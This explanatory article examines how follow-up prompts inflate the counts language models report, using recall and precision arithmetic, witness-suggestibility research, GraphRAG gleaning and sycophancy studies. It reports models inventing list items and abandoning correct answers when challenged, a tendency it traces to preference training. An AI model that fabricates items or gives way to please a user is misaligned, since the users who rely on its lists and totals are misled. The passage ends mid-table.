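# Acquiescence and fabricated recall: why follow-up questions inflate the quantities language models report

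## Repeated questioning, genuine recall and acquiescence

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People now use these models to list and count things, such as the obligations in a contract, the errors in a program, or the files an automated assistant changed. If the user then asks whether the list is complete, the model often adds items, which raises the total. Some of these are real items that the first answer missed, and others are made up.

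Suppose a user pastes a commercial lease into a chatbot and asks for every obligation it places on the tenant. The model lists seven. The user asks "Did you forget anything?", and the model adds two. The user asks again and gets two more, for a total of eleven. The lease may or may not contain eleven obligations, because the total depends partly on the document and partly on the number of follow-up prompts, which are later questions in the same conversation that ask for more of what the user already asked for. With the same lease and the same model, a user who stopped after the first answer would have gotten seven, and one who asked a third time might have gotten thirteen.

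### What an answer can draw on

A late addition is genuine recall if it is true and the model had a basis for reporting it. In the lease example, the lease was part of the model's context, the text a model can read when it answers, which also includes the conversation so far. Both conditions therefore depend on whether the lease contains the added obligation, which anyone with a copy can check.

Checking is harder when the answer is based on training. A user might ask, with no document attached, what obligations commercial leases usually place on tenants. The model then relies on its parameters, the numerical weights learned in training that determine its output. An item counts as genuine recall if it is true and the training material supplied it, but outsiders rarely see that material, and a good estimate can look the same as a memory.

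*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), a study of models that stand in for survey respondents, tested whether models could recall the figures for a named question in a published survey. The models declined in all 180 calls when "unknown" was an acceptable answer. When the researchers removed that option and demanded a best recollection, two models complied. Their figures were off by an average of 7.11 and 7.27 points, compared with 7.65 and 8.84 points under a neutral prompt. Because the forced answers were slightly more accurate, the researchers could not rule out a weak element of retrieval. When asked where such figures came from, the models named the right source in 30 of 90 replies. They never did so for three sets of questions from an American election study, and 20 of those 45 replies wrongly credited the Pew Research Center.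 "Did you forget anything?" puts less pressure on a model than the demand in this study, since the model can still answer "no". Still, the 180 refusals did not prove that the models had nothing to report, and the figures they gave under pressure were at best partly recall.

The record of a model's own actions is another possible basis for genuine recall. An agent is a model that can run commands, edit files or search the web, and its software normally writes each command and result into the transcript. If someone asks the agent how many files it deleted, reporting a deletion shown in the transcript is genuine recall. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as functions without memory, though people tend to imagine that an agent also remembers what it did. A model's parameters do not change between calls, so anything from an earlier call must be in the new prompt. Commercial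 chatbots partly hide this by feeding earlier output back in without showing the user. If the software never logged a step, or trimmed it from a long transcript, the agent has no record of it.

The model has no basis for answering some questions, such as how many other users asked about leases yesterday or what happened in an office where nobody took notes. Some products copy notes from earlier sessions into the context, and the model can then recall only what those notes contain. Without them, a specific answer about other sessions is a fabricated item, meaning an item the model reports although nothing in its context, its training or the record supports it. If the model guesses "three" and the server log happens to show three, the figure is true, but it is not recall, because the model had no access to the log.

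### Recall rate and precision

Suppose a lawyer reads the lease and finds ten obligations. The model's first seven are among them, and so are the two it added from an annex after the first follow-up prompt. The last two, a duty to insure the windows and a duty to repaint every three years, appear in many leases but not in this one.

The recall rate is the share of all true items that the model reported. Precision is the share of reported items that are true.

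| | Items reported | True items among them | Recall rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 7 | 7 | 70% | 100% |
| After one follow-up prompt | 9 | 9 | 90% | 100% |
| After two follow-up prompts | 11 | 9 | 90% | 82% |

The reported count follows from the two ratios. Write *T* for the true number of items, *N* for the number reported, *R* for the recall rate and *P* for precision. The true items in the list number *T* × *R*, and they also number *N* × *P*, so

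*N* = *T* × *R* / *P*.

With the final figures this gives 10 × 0.90 / 0.82, or eleven. The formula also shows that a count alone reveals little about an answer's accuracy. The count is exactly right whenever the recall rate equals precision, even if both are poor. For example, a model that found five of the ten obligations and invented five others would report ten. When the count rises between answers, the cause may be better recall, worse precision or both. Judging a single follow-up prompt therefore requires its marginal precision, the share of the items it added that are true. This was 100% for the first follow-up prompt and zero for the second.

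Psychologists who study memory use the same two ratios under other names. Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, call the recall rate "input-bound accuracy" and precision "output-bound accuracy", and compare them to "the whole truth" and "nothing but the truth" in the courtroom oath. Laboratory studies mostly report input-bound accuracy, because the experimenter chose the material and knows everything there was to remember. Nobody has that full list for a real witness, so only output-bound accuracy can be measured. A user without a lawyer is in the same position. They can look up each of the eleven items in the lease, but they would have to read the whole lease to learn what is missing.

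### Acquiescence and suggestibility in people

Interviewers and survey researchers met the problem of invited answers long before language models existed. Acquiescence, in survey research, is the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they are. The survey methodologist Jon Krosnick defined it in 1999 as a tendency to "endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content", and put the size of the effect at about 10%, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). One explanation is deference: people treat the questionnaire as an authority and avoid contradicting it. (An early test of agree/disagree items on models found no consistent pattern.)

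For lists and counts, acquiescence has to be defined more broadly, as answering in the direction a question invites, whatever the facts. This includes supplying an item because someone asked for one. The broader definition matters because a respondent who goes along with the suggestion in "Did you forget anything?" has to come up with a missing item, while agreeing with a statement on a survey only requires ticking a box.

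In 1983, the psychologist Gísli Guðjónsson built a test that separately measures two ways questioning can distort answers. The examiner reads out a short story, asks the subject to recall it freely, and then asks twenty questions, fifteen of them suggestive. The "yield" score is the number of suggestive questions the subject goes along with. The examiner then tells the subject that there were mistakes and repeats the questions. The "shift" score is the number of answers that change. In a sample of 195 people, the average yield rose from 4.9 out of 15 in the first round to 6.9 in the second, and the average shift was 3.6.

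Yield and shift correlate weakly or not at all, so a person who falls for leading questions does not necessarily back down under criticism. A follow-up prompt combines a little of the pressure behind each. It hints that something is missing and that the first answer was not good enough, and the second hint is stronger when the prompt is repeated. However, this is much milder than an examiner announcing mistakes, and the scores don't measure how often a follow-up would produce an invented item. There is also long-standing doubt about what the test measures, because a subject who comes to believe the suggestion scores the same as one who merely goes along with it. Experiments by Mastroberardino in 2013 suggested that shifted answers come mainly from compliance rather than belief.

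Experiments on forced fabrication go further and deny some participants the option of refusing. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (2023) describes the first such experiment, in which children and adults watched a film clip and then answered questions, some about things that never happened, such as what a thief had stolen when there was no theft. One group had to answer everything and guess if necessary, while the other answered only when sure. A week later the experimenters asked everyone which details they had actually seen. Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, used a similar set-up in which the interviewer told participants that some of their invented answers were correct and responded to others with a neutral "O.K." After a week participants had false memories of things they had knowingly made up, and confirmation made these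 more common.

In *Inventing stories*, the experiment closest to an unwanted "anything else?", Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) pressed witnesses to make up entire events. The participants resisted, then gave in, and many later freely reported the events as things they remembered. Their resistance shows that they knew at the time they had nothing to report, and that they answered because they were pressed. In all these studies, the participants who made things up had been told to answer; only the comparison group in the first experiment could decline. The studies therefore show what insistence can do, but not how much of that effect a polite follow-up prompt would have.

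### Second attempts that bring back true memories

Interviewers have good reason to ask more than once. Anthropologists use free listing, in which a person names everything they can think of in some category, such as medicinal plants. Brewer (2002), in *Supplementary Interviewing Techniques to Maximize Output in Free Listing Tasks*, notes that people often leave out items they know, because they forget them or do not understand that the interviewer wants all of them. Broad topics make this worse, according to *Considerations for Collecting Freelists in the Field* (2005), because people work through the topic one subcategory at a time and skip some items. Interviewers therefore prompt for more. Researchers who survey social networks do the same when they ask respondents to name the people they confide in and follow up with "anyone else?". In this kind of work the late names usually go into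 the data unchecked, since the respondent is the only authority, so the practice offers little evidence about their precision.

Eyewitness researchers can check what witnesses recall against the film they were shown. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One*, showed 80 people a two-minute video of a man stalking a woman on her way home, and interviewed each of them twice, at most several days apart. The interviewers asked for every detail but told the witnesses not to guess and said it was fine not to know. Witnesses gave an average of 63.35 correct details and 12.06 errors in the first interview. Adding the new material from the second interview raised the totals to 77.97 and 18.09, and lowered the accuracy of the combined account from .84 to .81.

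The combined figure understates this loss of accuracy because most of the details in it come from the first interview. Subtracting those leaves about 14.6 new correct details and 6.0 new errors, a marginal precision of roughly 71%, compared with 84% for the first interview. The number of new correct details also depended on the delay before the first interview. Witnesses first interviewed right after the film gained about 16 correct details from the second interview. Those who had waited a week had less true material left to recover and gained only 11, yet every group added about six new errors.

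Stanley and Benjamin used a simpler task to test whether details recalled late are less accurate. Students studied 60 drawings of everyday objects and then, in several sessions a few minutes apart, typed the names of all they could remember. Objects that first appeared in a later session were less often correct than those a student reported every time, but as accurate as those a student reported early and then dropped. Stanley and Benjamin conclude that inconsistency predicts error and lateness does not. They attribute the inconsistency to mental cues that drift from one attempt to the next, so that a person recalls a weak memory on some attempts but not on others. They add that people may also lower their standard on a later attempt and report things they are unsure of, and they kept the sessions identical partly to prevent this. A follow-up prompt that implies there is more to find could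 well encourage it.

Findings differ on whether a few inconsistent items make the rest of an account less reliable. *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* (Krix, Sauerland and colleagues, 2015) cites research in which consistency had little or no relation to overall accuracy, contrary to what police officers and lawyers believe. Stanley and Benjamin found that less consistent students were also less accurate on the items they reported every time, though the students were recalling a list of pictures, not a crime.

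Repetition does not always improve recall either. In *Preserving the Past*, children with and without intellectual disabilities gave more information at their first interview than at their second. In tests designed to induce false recall, people who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" often recall "sleep", which was not on it. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) report that over repeated attempts at such tests, correct recall tends to hold steady while false recall tends to increase. Together, the human studies suggest that a second question mostly brings back true details if the person really saw the event and may answer "nothing more". They also suggest that more of the added details are invented when the interviewer rules out that answer or the material strongly suggests an item that was never there.

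### Where the comparison with people stops

A witness at a second interview returns to a memory that exists apart from their first answers. A language model has no separate memory of the lease to search between turns. Its second answer comes from a new run over the whole transcript, which includes the lease, the request, the seven items and the question "Did you forget anything?". Late additions can be genuine because the new run can pick up a clause that the first one missed. But the question is also part of the input, so it can influence the answer. If there was never a document, the new run can draw only on the conversation and what the model learned in training.

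Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models retain information from one turn to the next without writing it down. They told a model to think of a number from one to ten, supplied a reply in which it said that it had, and then asked in separate trials whether the number was one, whether it was two, and so on. If a model settles on a number, its rates of "yes" across the ten questions must add up to 1. For eleven of the seventeen models the sum was 0.05 or less, because they answered "no" to nearly every question. One version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.085, but this was a coincidence, since its sum was 2.18 when the range was one to three and zero when it was one to thirty. In principle a model could choose a number while processing the reply and recover it when it reads that text again,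 but these models, from 2024 and 2025, did not.

The same researchers had models play a version of twenty questions, with up to 250 questions about a hidden object. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average. It had no actual object to check its answers against, so each answer had to be consistent with all the earlier ones, and eventually one was not. This is a guessing game and not a listing task, but it is directly relevant to any follow-up prompt about something the transcript does not contain, because the model can then only make its reply consistent with the conversation.

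Models can still make errors that look human. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4, now an old model, the word lists from the "sleep" experiments. It recognised every word it had studied, whereas a person would have forgotten some from the middle of the list. It also "recognised" 11% of the related words that were never on the lists, about twice its rate for other unstudied words. The insurance and repainting duties in the lease example are errors of this type, because a model can add them by association with the real obligations even when it has lost nothing from the document.

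Such an addition also changes the input for the next answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that when a model has little information on a topic, the presence of a claim in its context raises its confidence in that claim. They asked Qwen3-8B about ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, one candidate at a time. Its confidence in rival answers often added up to more than 100%, and the totals were higher on average for questions it had got wrong. They liken this to human suggestibility. They did not test claims that the model itself had added to a list earlier in a conversation, so applying their finding to follow-up prompts is an inference. The witnesses in the fabrication experiments mistook their inventions for memories only after some time had passed, but a model needs no such delay. Once it has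 written down the duty to insure the windows, that duty is in its context alongside the nine real obligations, and the model can count it with them when the user asks for the total.

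## How a count grows with each further pass

A document contains a limited number of true items, so each one a model recovers leaves fewer to find, but the model can always invent another false one, such as a duty that a lease might contain. A short formula shows how both affect the total when a user keeps asking for more.

### The expected count after several follow-up prompts

As before, *T* is the true number of items and *N* the number reported. The first answer includes a fraction *r* of the true items and *F*₀ false ones. Each follow-up answer adds a fraction *h* of the true items still missing and *f* false ones. False items include fabrications, misreadings of the source, and repeats of items already listed.

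The first answer leaves *T*(1 − *r*) true items missing. One follow-up prompt reduces that to *T*(1 − *r*)(1 − *h*), and *k* of them reduce it to *T*(1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)ᵏ. Subtracting the missing items from *T* gives the true items on the list, and adding the false ones gives the expected count:

*N*ₖ = *T*[1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)ᵏ] + *F*₀ + *kf*

Suppose a longer lease contains 20 obligations. The model reports 70% of them in its first answer, along with one false item. Each follow-up prompt recovers 30% of the obligations still missing and adds two false ones. These values are illustrative, and the fractions in the table are averages over many conversations.

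| Follow-up prompts | True items | False items | Total reported | Recall rate | Precision | Marginal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 1 | 15.0 | 70% | 93% | – |
| 1 | 15.8 | 3 | 18.8 | 79% | 84% | 47% |
| 2 | 17.1 | 5 | 22.1 | 85% | 77% | 39% |
| 3 | 17.9 | 7 | 24.9 | 90% | 72% | 31% |

The total passes 20 at the second follow-up prompt because the list now contains five false items, even though about three obligations are still missing. The user cannot tell from the conversation when this happens.

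Marginal precision falls every round. For follow-up prompt number *k*, the expected number of recovered items is *T*(1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)ᵏ⁻¹*h*, and marginal precision is that number divided by the sum of that number and *f*. In the example, the recovered items shrink from 1.8 to 1.26 to 0.88, while the false items stay at two per round. Precision for the whole list falls more slowly because the list still includes the first answer, its most accurate part. If the user kept asking, the number of true items would approach 20, and the total would keep rising by about two per round. If the first answer was already complete, every addition is false and marginal precision is zero from the first follow-up.

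The harm depends on what the user wants. The three follow-up prompts add about ten items, of which four are true. A user who checks each addition against the lease can remove the false ones and end up with nearly 18 of the 20 obligations instead of 14. For a user who only reads the total, the count goes from five too low to five too high.

The result is also sensitive to *f*. If each follow-up prompt added 0.2 false items instead of two, the totals would be 15, 17, 18.5 and 19.5. Marginal precision would start at 90% and still be 82% in the third round, and the total would not pass 20 until the fourth. Asking again would then be good practice even for someone who only wanted a number. Most of the extraction studies described below do not measure *f*.

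It is tempting to estimate the missing items from the way the totals grow. In the example the increases are 3.80, 3.26 and 2.88. If *h* and *f* really are constant, the shrinking of the increases is enough to work out both, and from them the six obligations missing from the first answer. But real conversations add whole items. Rounding the totals to 15, 19, 22 and 25 makes the increases 4, 3 and 3, and the same calculation then gives one missing obligation instead of six. (Capture–recapture estimates, which compare the items on separate lists, use more information than the totals.)

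### Why the rates would not stay constant

Constant *h* and *f* are simplifying assumptions. A model will usually recover the easiest items first, so *h* should fall with each pass. *RECAP* (2025), a study of how much text from books a model can reproduce from its training, found a steep fall of this kind. It gave DeepSeek-V3 feedback on its attempts at passages the model had not already reproduced well. Almost half the passages did not improve at all. Nearly all the improvement in the others came in the first round, and fewer than 20% of the passages benefited from further rounds. The procedure extracted almost nothing from books outside the training data, which suggests that the gains came from recall and not from answers given away in the feedback. Still, revising a passage with feedback differs from adding items to a list when asked "Did you forget anything?"

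Some items may have almost no chance of recovery. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) examined what a model did with correct answers that were already in its prompt. The model named 136 of 237 such answers (57.4%). All 136 were among the 50 highest-ranked entities, and the model never named an answer that appeared only in the prompt's list of relationships. In one case the prompt contained 18 of the 21 diseases that correctly answered a question, and the model named four. Position in the prompt does not fully explain the omissions, because in another case the model named a single drug and missed several that came earlier. These figures are for answers, with no follow-up prompt, but they suggest that *h* could be close to zero for some items and high for others. An average over both would overstate what a third or fourth request can recover.

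There is less evidence about *f*. A constant value would fit the study by Odinot and colleagues, in which witnesses' new errors hardly varied with the delay. In a language model, each false item joins the context and may make similar ones more likely, which would raise *f*. But the model may instead start to answer that the list is complete, in which case *h* and *f* both drop to zero. The formula also has no term for items that the model withdraws on a later pass.

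### Asking again as standard practice

Follow-up queries are routine in information extraction, which turns documents into lists of names, facts and relationships. OpenAI's *Prompt Engineering*, a guide for developers, recommended them in December 2023. The guide explained that a model listing excerpts from a document either writes another or stops after each one, and that with a large document it often stops too early. Follow-up queries could then find the excerpts it had missed. The sample query began "Are there more relevant excerpts? Take care not to repeat excerpts." The Decoder's article *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance* summarised the tactic as asking the model whether it had missed something in previous iterations.

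The sample query is close to "Did you forget anything?" and is fairly neutral, since a model can answer that there are no more excerpts. Invented excerpts are also easy to catch because, according to the same guide, software can verify quotations by matching them against the source. But a real excerpt that is irrelevant to the question would pass that test, and text matching cannot verify a paraphrased obligation. By July 2026 the tactic was no longer in the guide. The newer version, OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, suggests telling an agent to break a request into its parts and confirm that each is complete. That gives the model something definite to check, at least when the parts are known in advance.

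The best-known form of repeated extraction is "gleaning", which Microsoft researchers built into a system called GraphRAG in 2024. GraphRAG answers questions about large collections of documents, and to do so it first has a model build a network of the entities in them, such as people, places and organisations, and the relationships between them. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, describe the gleaning procedure, which runs as follows:

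1. The software splits the documents into chunks and asks the model to list the entities and relationships in each one.
2. It shows the model the entities it has extracted and asks whether that is all of them. A setting called a logit bias raises the scores of particular words so far that the model has to reply with a yes or a no.
3. If the model replies that it missed some, the software continues the conversation with the statement that "MANY entities were missed in the last extraction", and the model adds more.
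4. The software repeats the check and the request up to a maximum number of rounds.

The word "MANY" is a fixed part of the prompt, so a model that missed one name gets the same statement as a model that missed thirty. The software has no independent count of the missed names. The yes/no check lets the model end the process, which a bare request for more would not. But the check in the prompts distributed with the software is also leading, since it starts "It appears some entities may have still been missed". Gleaning therefore puts more pressure on a model than "Did you forget anything?" does, and an observed gain from gleaning may not carry over to the milder question.

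Edge and colleagues added gleaning to save money. Larger chunks need fewer calls to the model, but the model finds less in each. On a sample dataset, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references with chunks of 600 tokens (the text fragments a model reads and writes) as with chunks of 2,400. The researchers report that gleaning let them use larger chunks without a drop in quality or "the forced introduction of noise". Their evidence is a chart of how many entity references the model detected at each chunk size and number of rounds. That number would rise whether or not the extra entities were really in the text, so the chart supports the claim that gleaning produces more entities but doesn't show how many of them are correct.

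GraphRAG tolerates duplicate entities because its later steps usually group them together, but duplicates inflate the count for a user who relies on the length of a list. In *Assessing the quality of information extraction* (Seitl, Kovářík and colleagues, 2024), a model extracted entities from long documents in 15 pieces and was then given one of the pieces a second time. It repeated none of the names it had already extracted when that was the first or second piece, but with the ninth piece, the score for repeated names was 0.74 on a scale from zero to one. The earlier extractions were still in its context, so it had the information it needed to avoid repeats. However, these were very long conversations that nearly filled the context window, and a list of seven obligations is much easier to keep track of.

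### What the measured gains consist of

Seitl and colleagues also tested how many times it is worth asking a model for more entities. They had a preview version of GPT-4 extract the entities from a business document of about 12,000 characters, then asked it up to five times to process the document again and look for entities it had not yet extracted. The test used a real series of follow-up prompts, but only one document and a model from 2023.

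The first repetition helped most. It raised a score for how closely the extracted data matched the document's meaning from 0.54 to 0.63, and a score for relevance from 0.34 to 0.44. After three repetitions the scores were 0.76 and 0.47. Two more left the first nearly unchanged at 0.77 and lowered the second to 0.44. Most of the other scores also stalled or got worse after the third repetition, but a score for avoiding bias fell from the first one on, from 0.56 to 0.46 after three repetitions and 0.42 after five. The researchers took this as a sign that the risk of hallucination was growing. They settled on three repetitions for their other extractions from documents of this length.

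The curve resembles the one in the worked example, with shrinking gains and a growing downside, but the scores are indirect. They compare the extracted data, treated as a summary, with the whole document, and don't count true and false items. To get closer to a real recall rate, Seitl and colleagues proposed inserting made-up paragraphs into a document, each introducing a known entity, and checking how many the model extracts. This measures what a model misses but not what it invents, because someone would still have to check for entities that appear in neither the original document nor the inserted paragraphs.

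In a more recent test of *post-graph-rag*, a system that stores its network of entities in a PostgreSQL database, Rajah (2026) showed Llama-3.3-70B the entities and relationships it had already extracted from a chunk and asked only for what it had missed. Across 40 chunks of Wikipedia articles, the number of relationships rose from 321 to 450 (40%) and the number of entities from 403 to 447 (11%). Each gleaning pass requires one extra call per chunk.

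Rajah describes this as a gain in recall, but the figures are raw counts. A 40% rise in the count could come from a 40% rise in recall with precision unchanged, or equally from precision falling from 100% to 71% with no new true relationships. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the counts alone can't be used to determine where. The system does reject malformed entries, such as relationships labelled only "relates to" and entities named "he" or "the company". But these filters check the form of an entry, so they would let through a specific, well-formed relationship that the article never mentions.

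Even the raw gain is uncertain, for two reasons. Rajah turned on gleaning at the same time as alias merging, which combines names such as "Babbage" and "Charles Babbage" into one entity. Merging lowers the number of entities, so gleaning alone may have added more than 44. The comparison also uses only one run of each version, and rebuilding the network can change results a good deal. In another of Rajah's tests, the same version of the system scored 75%, 70% and 60% on the same questions after its network had been rebuilt.

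The choice of model affected the count even more than gleaning did. Four models processed the same 40 chunks with one gleaning pass each, and the number of relationships ranged from 417 to 705. Since the text was identical, most of that range must reflect differences in what the models missed, what they made up and what they counted as a relationship worth listing. Differences in what counts are a problem for any tally of loosely defined items. A user would have to decide whether "pay rent monthly, in advance, by bank transfer" is one obligation or three before asking whether a model missed any.

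Studies with an answer key show that collecting more answers can add both true and false items. *Beyond Agreement* (2026) had several models extract biomedical terms from texts with the correct terms already marked. Pooling every term the models reported gave the highest recall but let in many false terms. Keeping only the terms that all the models reported raised precision to 94% but recovered just 11.5% of the correct ones. Each model answered once, and different models' mistakes probably overlap less than those of one model asked repeatedly, so pooling may add more true items than follow-up prompts would. Repeated review of documents and code can do much worse. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round added 0.34 to 0.43 true findings per item reviewed, against 3.2 to 4.5 false ones.

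### Prompts that bring back what was missing

Some later prompts do recover true items. The most direct evidence concerns retrieval-induced forgetting, in which people who practise recalling some members of a group often find the others harder to recall afterwards. In *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, a 2026 workshop paper, Li and Wang report something similar in two versions of Qwen-2.5. After they had a model elaborate on one of several related items in its context, its recall of the others dropped by 11.2 percentage points in the smaller version and 24.9 in the larger, even though all the items were still in the context.

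A single prompt to "list every item by name" after the elaboration recovered 100% of the deficit in the smaller version and 98% in the larger. When the same text came before the elaboration, it recovered half as much in the smaller version and slightly worsened the deficit in the larger.

This could happen with a lease if a user discussed the repair clause at length and then asked for a full list of obligations. The model might leave out several that it would have named at the start. It might add them when asked again, and those additions would be genuine recall. However, it is unclear whether the prompt in this experiment contained the item names. Li and Wang quote it as an instruction to list the items, but they also call it an "item-name list" whose content they kept the same in both positions. If it did contain the names, the model only had to repeat them, and the result would be little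 evidence of how a model responds to a question that contains no names.

Li and Wang's analysis of the model's internal workings found that, after the prompt, the later layers of the network paid 0.42 times the normal level of attention to the original items. They conclude that the prompt leaves the originals suppressed and places a fresh copy of the items in the recent part of the context, where the model can reach them more easily. The analysis is compatible with the copy coming either from names in the prompt or from names the model writes in reply. If it comes from the reply, writing out the full list helps the model's later answers, but it would also make any false item in that list easier to reach.

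Reminders can also get a model to follow instructions it would otherwise neglect. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase, together with other tasks. When given only the formatting instructions, the models followed 86% to 89% of them. When they also had to solve five arithmetic problems, compliance fell to between 67% and 72%. It fell most for instructions about the end of the answer and fell little for bans on particular words or on commas. When the prompt included a reminder along with the same five problems, compliance was between 93% and 100%.

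The reminder was a sentence at the end of the original prompt, so nobody asked the models a second question. The prompt also restated the instruction under a heading in capitals, and the template with the reminder left out the original writing task. The study therefore shows that making the instruction more prominent and giving the models less to do improve compliance, but not how much the reminder contributed. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions also fell, from 77.8% with no formatting instruction to 68.4% with an instruction and reminder.

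A reminder about a specific instruction in the prompt carries little risk of fabrication, because the model can look the instruction up. If it forgot to end with a particular phrase, for example, it can find the phrase in the prompt. But a model asked "Did you forget anything?" isn't told what is missing, or whether anything is.

Not every prompt about memory helps. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models on sequences in which the same entries repeatedly received new values, and asked for the latest value. Old values interfere with the new one in this task. Telling a model to forget the earlier values raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points after 100 updates, and telling it to focus on the relevant part did not help. The instruction to forget mainly changed which errors the models made. They tended to report values from just before the instruction instead of the correct value,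 which was the last in the sequence.

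## What a follow-up question tells the model

People tend to ask "Did you forget anything?" when they suspect an omission. A tenant may remember a clause about the garden that is not on the model's list, or seven obligations may seem few for a forty-page lease. The question is then evidence that the list is incomplete, so it is sensible for the model to check the lease again. The evidence is weaker the more likely the same person would have been to ask about a complete list.

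### The question as evidence

Suppose 30% of first answers leave something out, and users ask the follow-up question after 60% of the incomplete answers and 20% of the complete ones. In 1,000 conversations, 300 first answers are incomplete, and 180 of those users ask. The other 700 are complete, but 140 users ask anyway. So 180 of the 320 people who ask, or about 56%, have an incomplete list. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

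P(omission | question) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

These figures are illustrative. The question's effect on the starting probability of 0.3 depends only on the ratio of the two asking rates, which here is three to one. A lawyer who has already read the lease might ask the question after 90% of incomplete answers and 5% of complete ones, which would raise the probability of an omission to 0.89.

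Survey researchers and auditors often work from a script and put the same follow-up prompt to every respondent, whatever the first answer was. They ask after 100% of incomplete answers and 100% of complete ones:

P(omission | scripted question) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

A scripted question therefore provides no evidence and should not change the estimate. This is also true if the script puts the question to a random half of respondents. GraphRAG's completeness check is scripted too, because the software sends it after every extraction.

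The wording is the same in both cases, though, and a model often has no information about which case applies. If half of all conversations followed a script and the other half involved users like those in the first example, the question would come after 80% of incomplete answers and 60% of complete ones, so the right estimate would be 0.36. A model that always responded as if a suspicious user had asked would overestimate the chance of an omission in every scripted conversation, because the researcher's question would act as an unintended hint.

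Even a well-founded suspicion that something is missing is little evidence of what it is. Suppose the first answer left out at most one obligation, and twenty duties common in leases are equally likely to be the missing one. The follow-up question raises each duty's chance of being in the lease but not on the list from 1.5% to 2.8%. The duty to insure the windows is one of the twenty, so the question provides almost no support for adding it. The suspicion is a reason to reread the lease, but any addition needs support from the lease itself.

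If a second reading catches a missing obligation 30% of the time, as in the earlier worked example, then finding nothing lowers the probability of an omission from 0.56 to 0.47. If the question is scripted, the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.23. In both cases, "Nothing is missing" would then be true more often than not, although models cannot easily tell that a list is complete.

### How training can reward a longer list

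Developers train chat models partly on human preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and training makes replies like the chosen one more likely. If the prompt is "Did you forget anything?", one reply might say nothing is missing, and the other might apologise and add a duty to insure the windows. A rater who doesn't check the lease may well find the apology and the extra item more helpful.

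As a made-up example, suppose one rater in five checks the lease and rejects the invented duty, while the others choose the longer reply 70% of the time. The longer reply, with the invented duty, wins 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of the comparisons, so training favours it. The evidence for this mechanism comes from work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to believe or want. Tran (2026) reports in *Not One Belief* that Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to human judgments that reward agreement. In experiments by Cheng (2025), people rated sycophantic replies about personal conflicts as higher in quality and were more inclined to return to the models that wrote them.

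OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to the model a few days after release because users complained that the chatbot praised any idea they had. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate likes and dislikes, according to Губайловский's article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more").

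Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, looked at the effect of training more directly, using four open models whose developers had published versions from different training stages. Agreement with a user's stated preference rose in all four models after the later stages. The sharpest rise came in OLMo 3.1 32B, at the stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Stating a preference raised that model's agreement by 19 points before this stage and by 42 points after it.

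Preference training does not always make models easier to lead. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, found that versions of Llama 2 trained on human feedback reacted less to leading survey questions than versions without that training. Preference training can also discourage invented items if raters have an answer key and mark those items down. The mechanism explains why a model might comply with a follow-up prompt, but not how often current models do. Most of the evidence on frequency comes from experiments in which a user challenges an answer.

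### Challenges that do not say what is wrong

The best-known early experiment of this kind is FlipFlop, described in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave ten models seven classification tasks, such as answering multiple-choice science questions and judging whether an argument is valid. After each answer, a simulated user challenged the model with one of five fixed lines. If the model's reply didn't clearly confirm or change its answer, the user asked for a final one. The researchers then compared the first and final answers with the correct ones.

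On average the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. Both figures varied widely with the wording of the follow-up. "Are you sure?", the line most like "Did you forget anything?", changed 27.3% of answers and lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57.3% and lowered accuracy by 22.9 points.

The simulated user followed a script that challenged right and wrong answers alike, so the challenges were no evidence of a mistake, and a perfectly informed model would not have changed its answers. After "Are you sure?", the models changed 36.4% of wrong answers and 24.8% of correct ones, so some of the changes reflected real uncertainty. Accuracy still fell because most first answers were correct.

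People also consider who is asking. Laban and colleagues cite research in which whether children changed an answer after a neutral query depended partly on how knowledgeable the questioner seemed. That is reasonable if the query is evidence of a mistake, since a knowledgeable person is more likely to ask when something is wrong.

All ten models are now old, and changing a classification differs from lengthening a list. A model that changes its answer from "valid" to "invalid" gives up its first answer, but it can add an eighth obligation to a list and keep the other seven. Adding may therefore be easier, although the model has to come up with something to add.

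Tran's experiment shows which part of a follow-up message does the work. It gave Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, of which the model answered 119 correctly, and then varied only the user's next message:

| User's next message | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 | 57% |
| Bare challenge ("I think that's wrong") | 12 | 71 | 30% |
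| Correct answer, no challenge | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| Correct answer with a challenge | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
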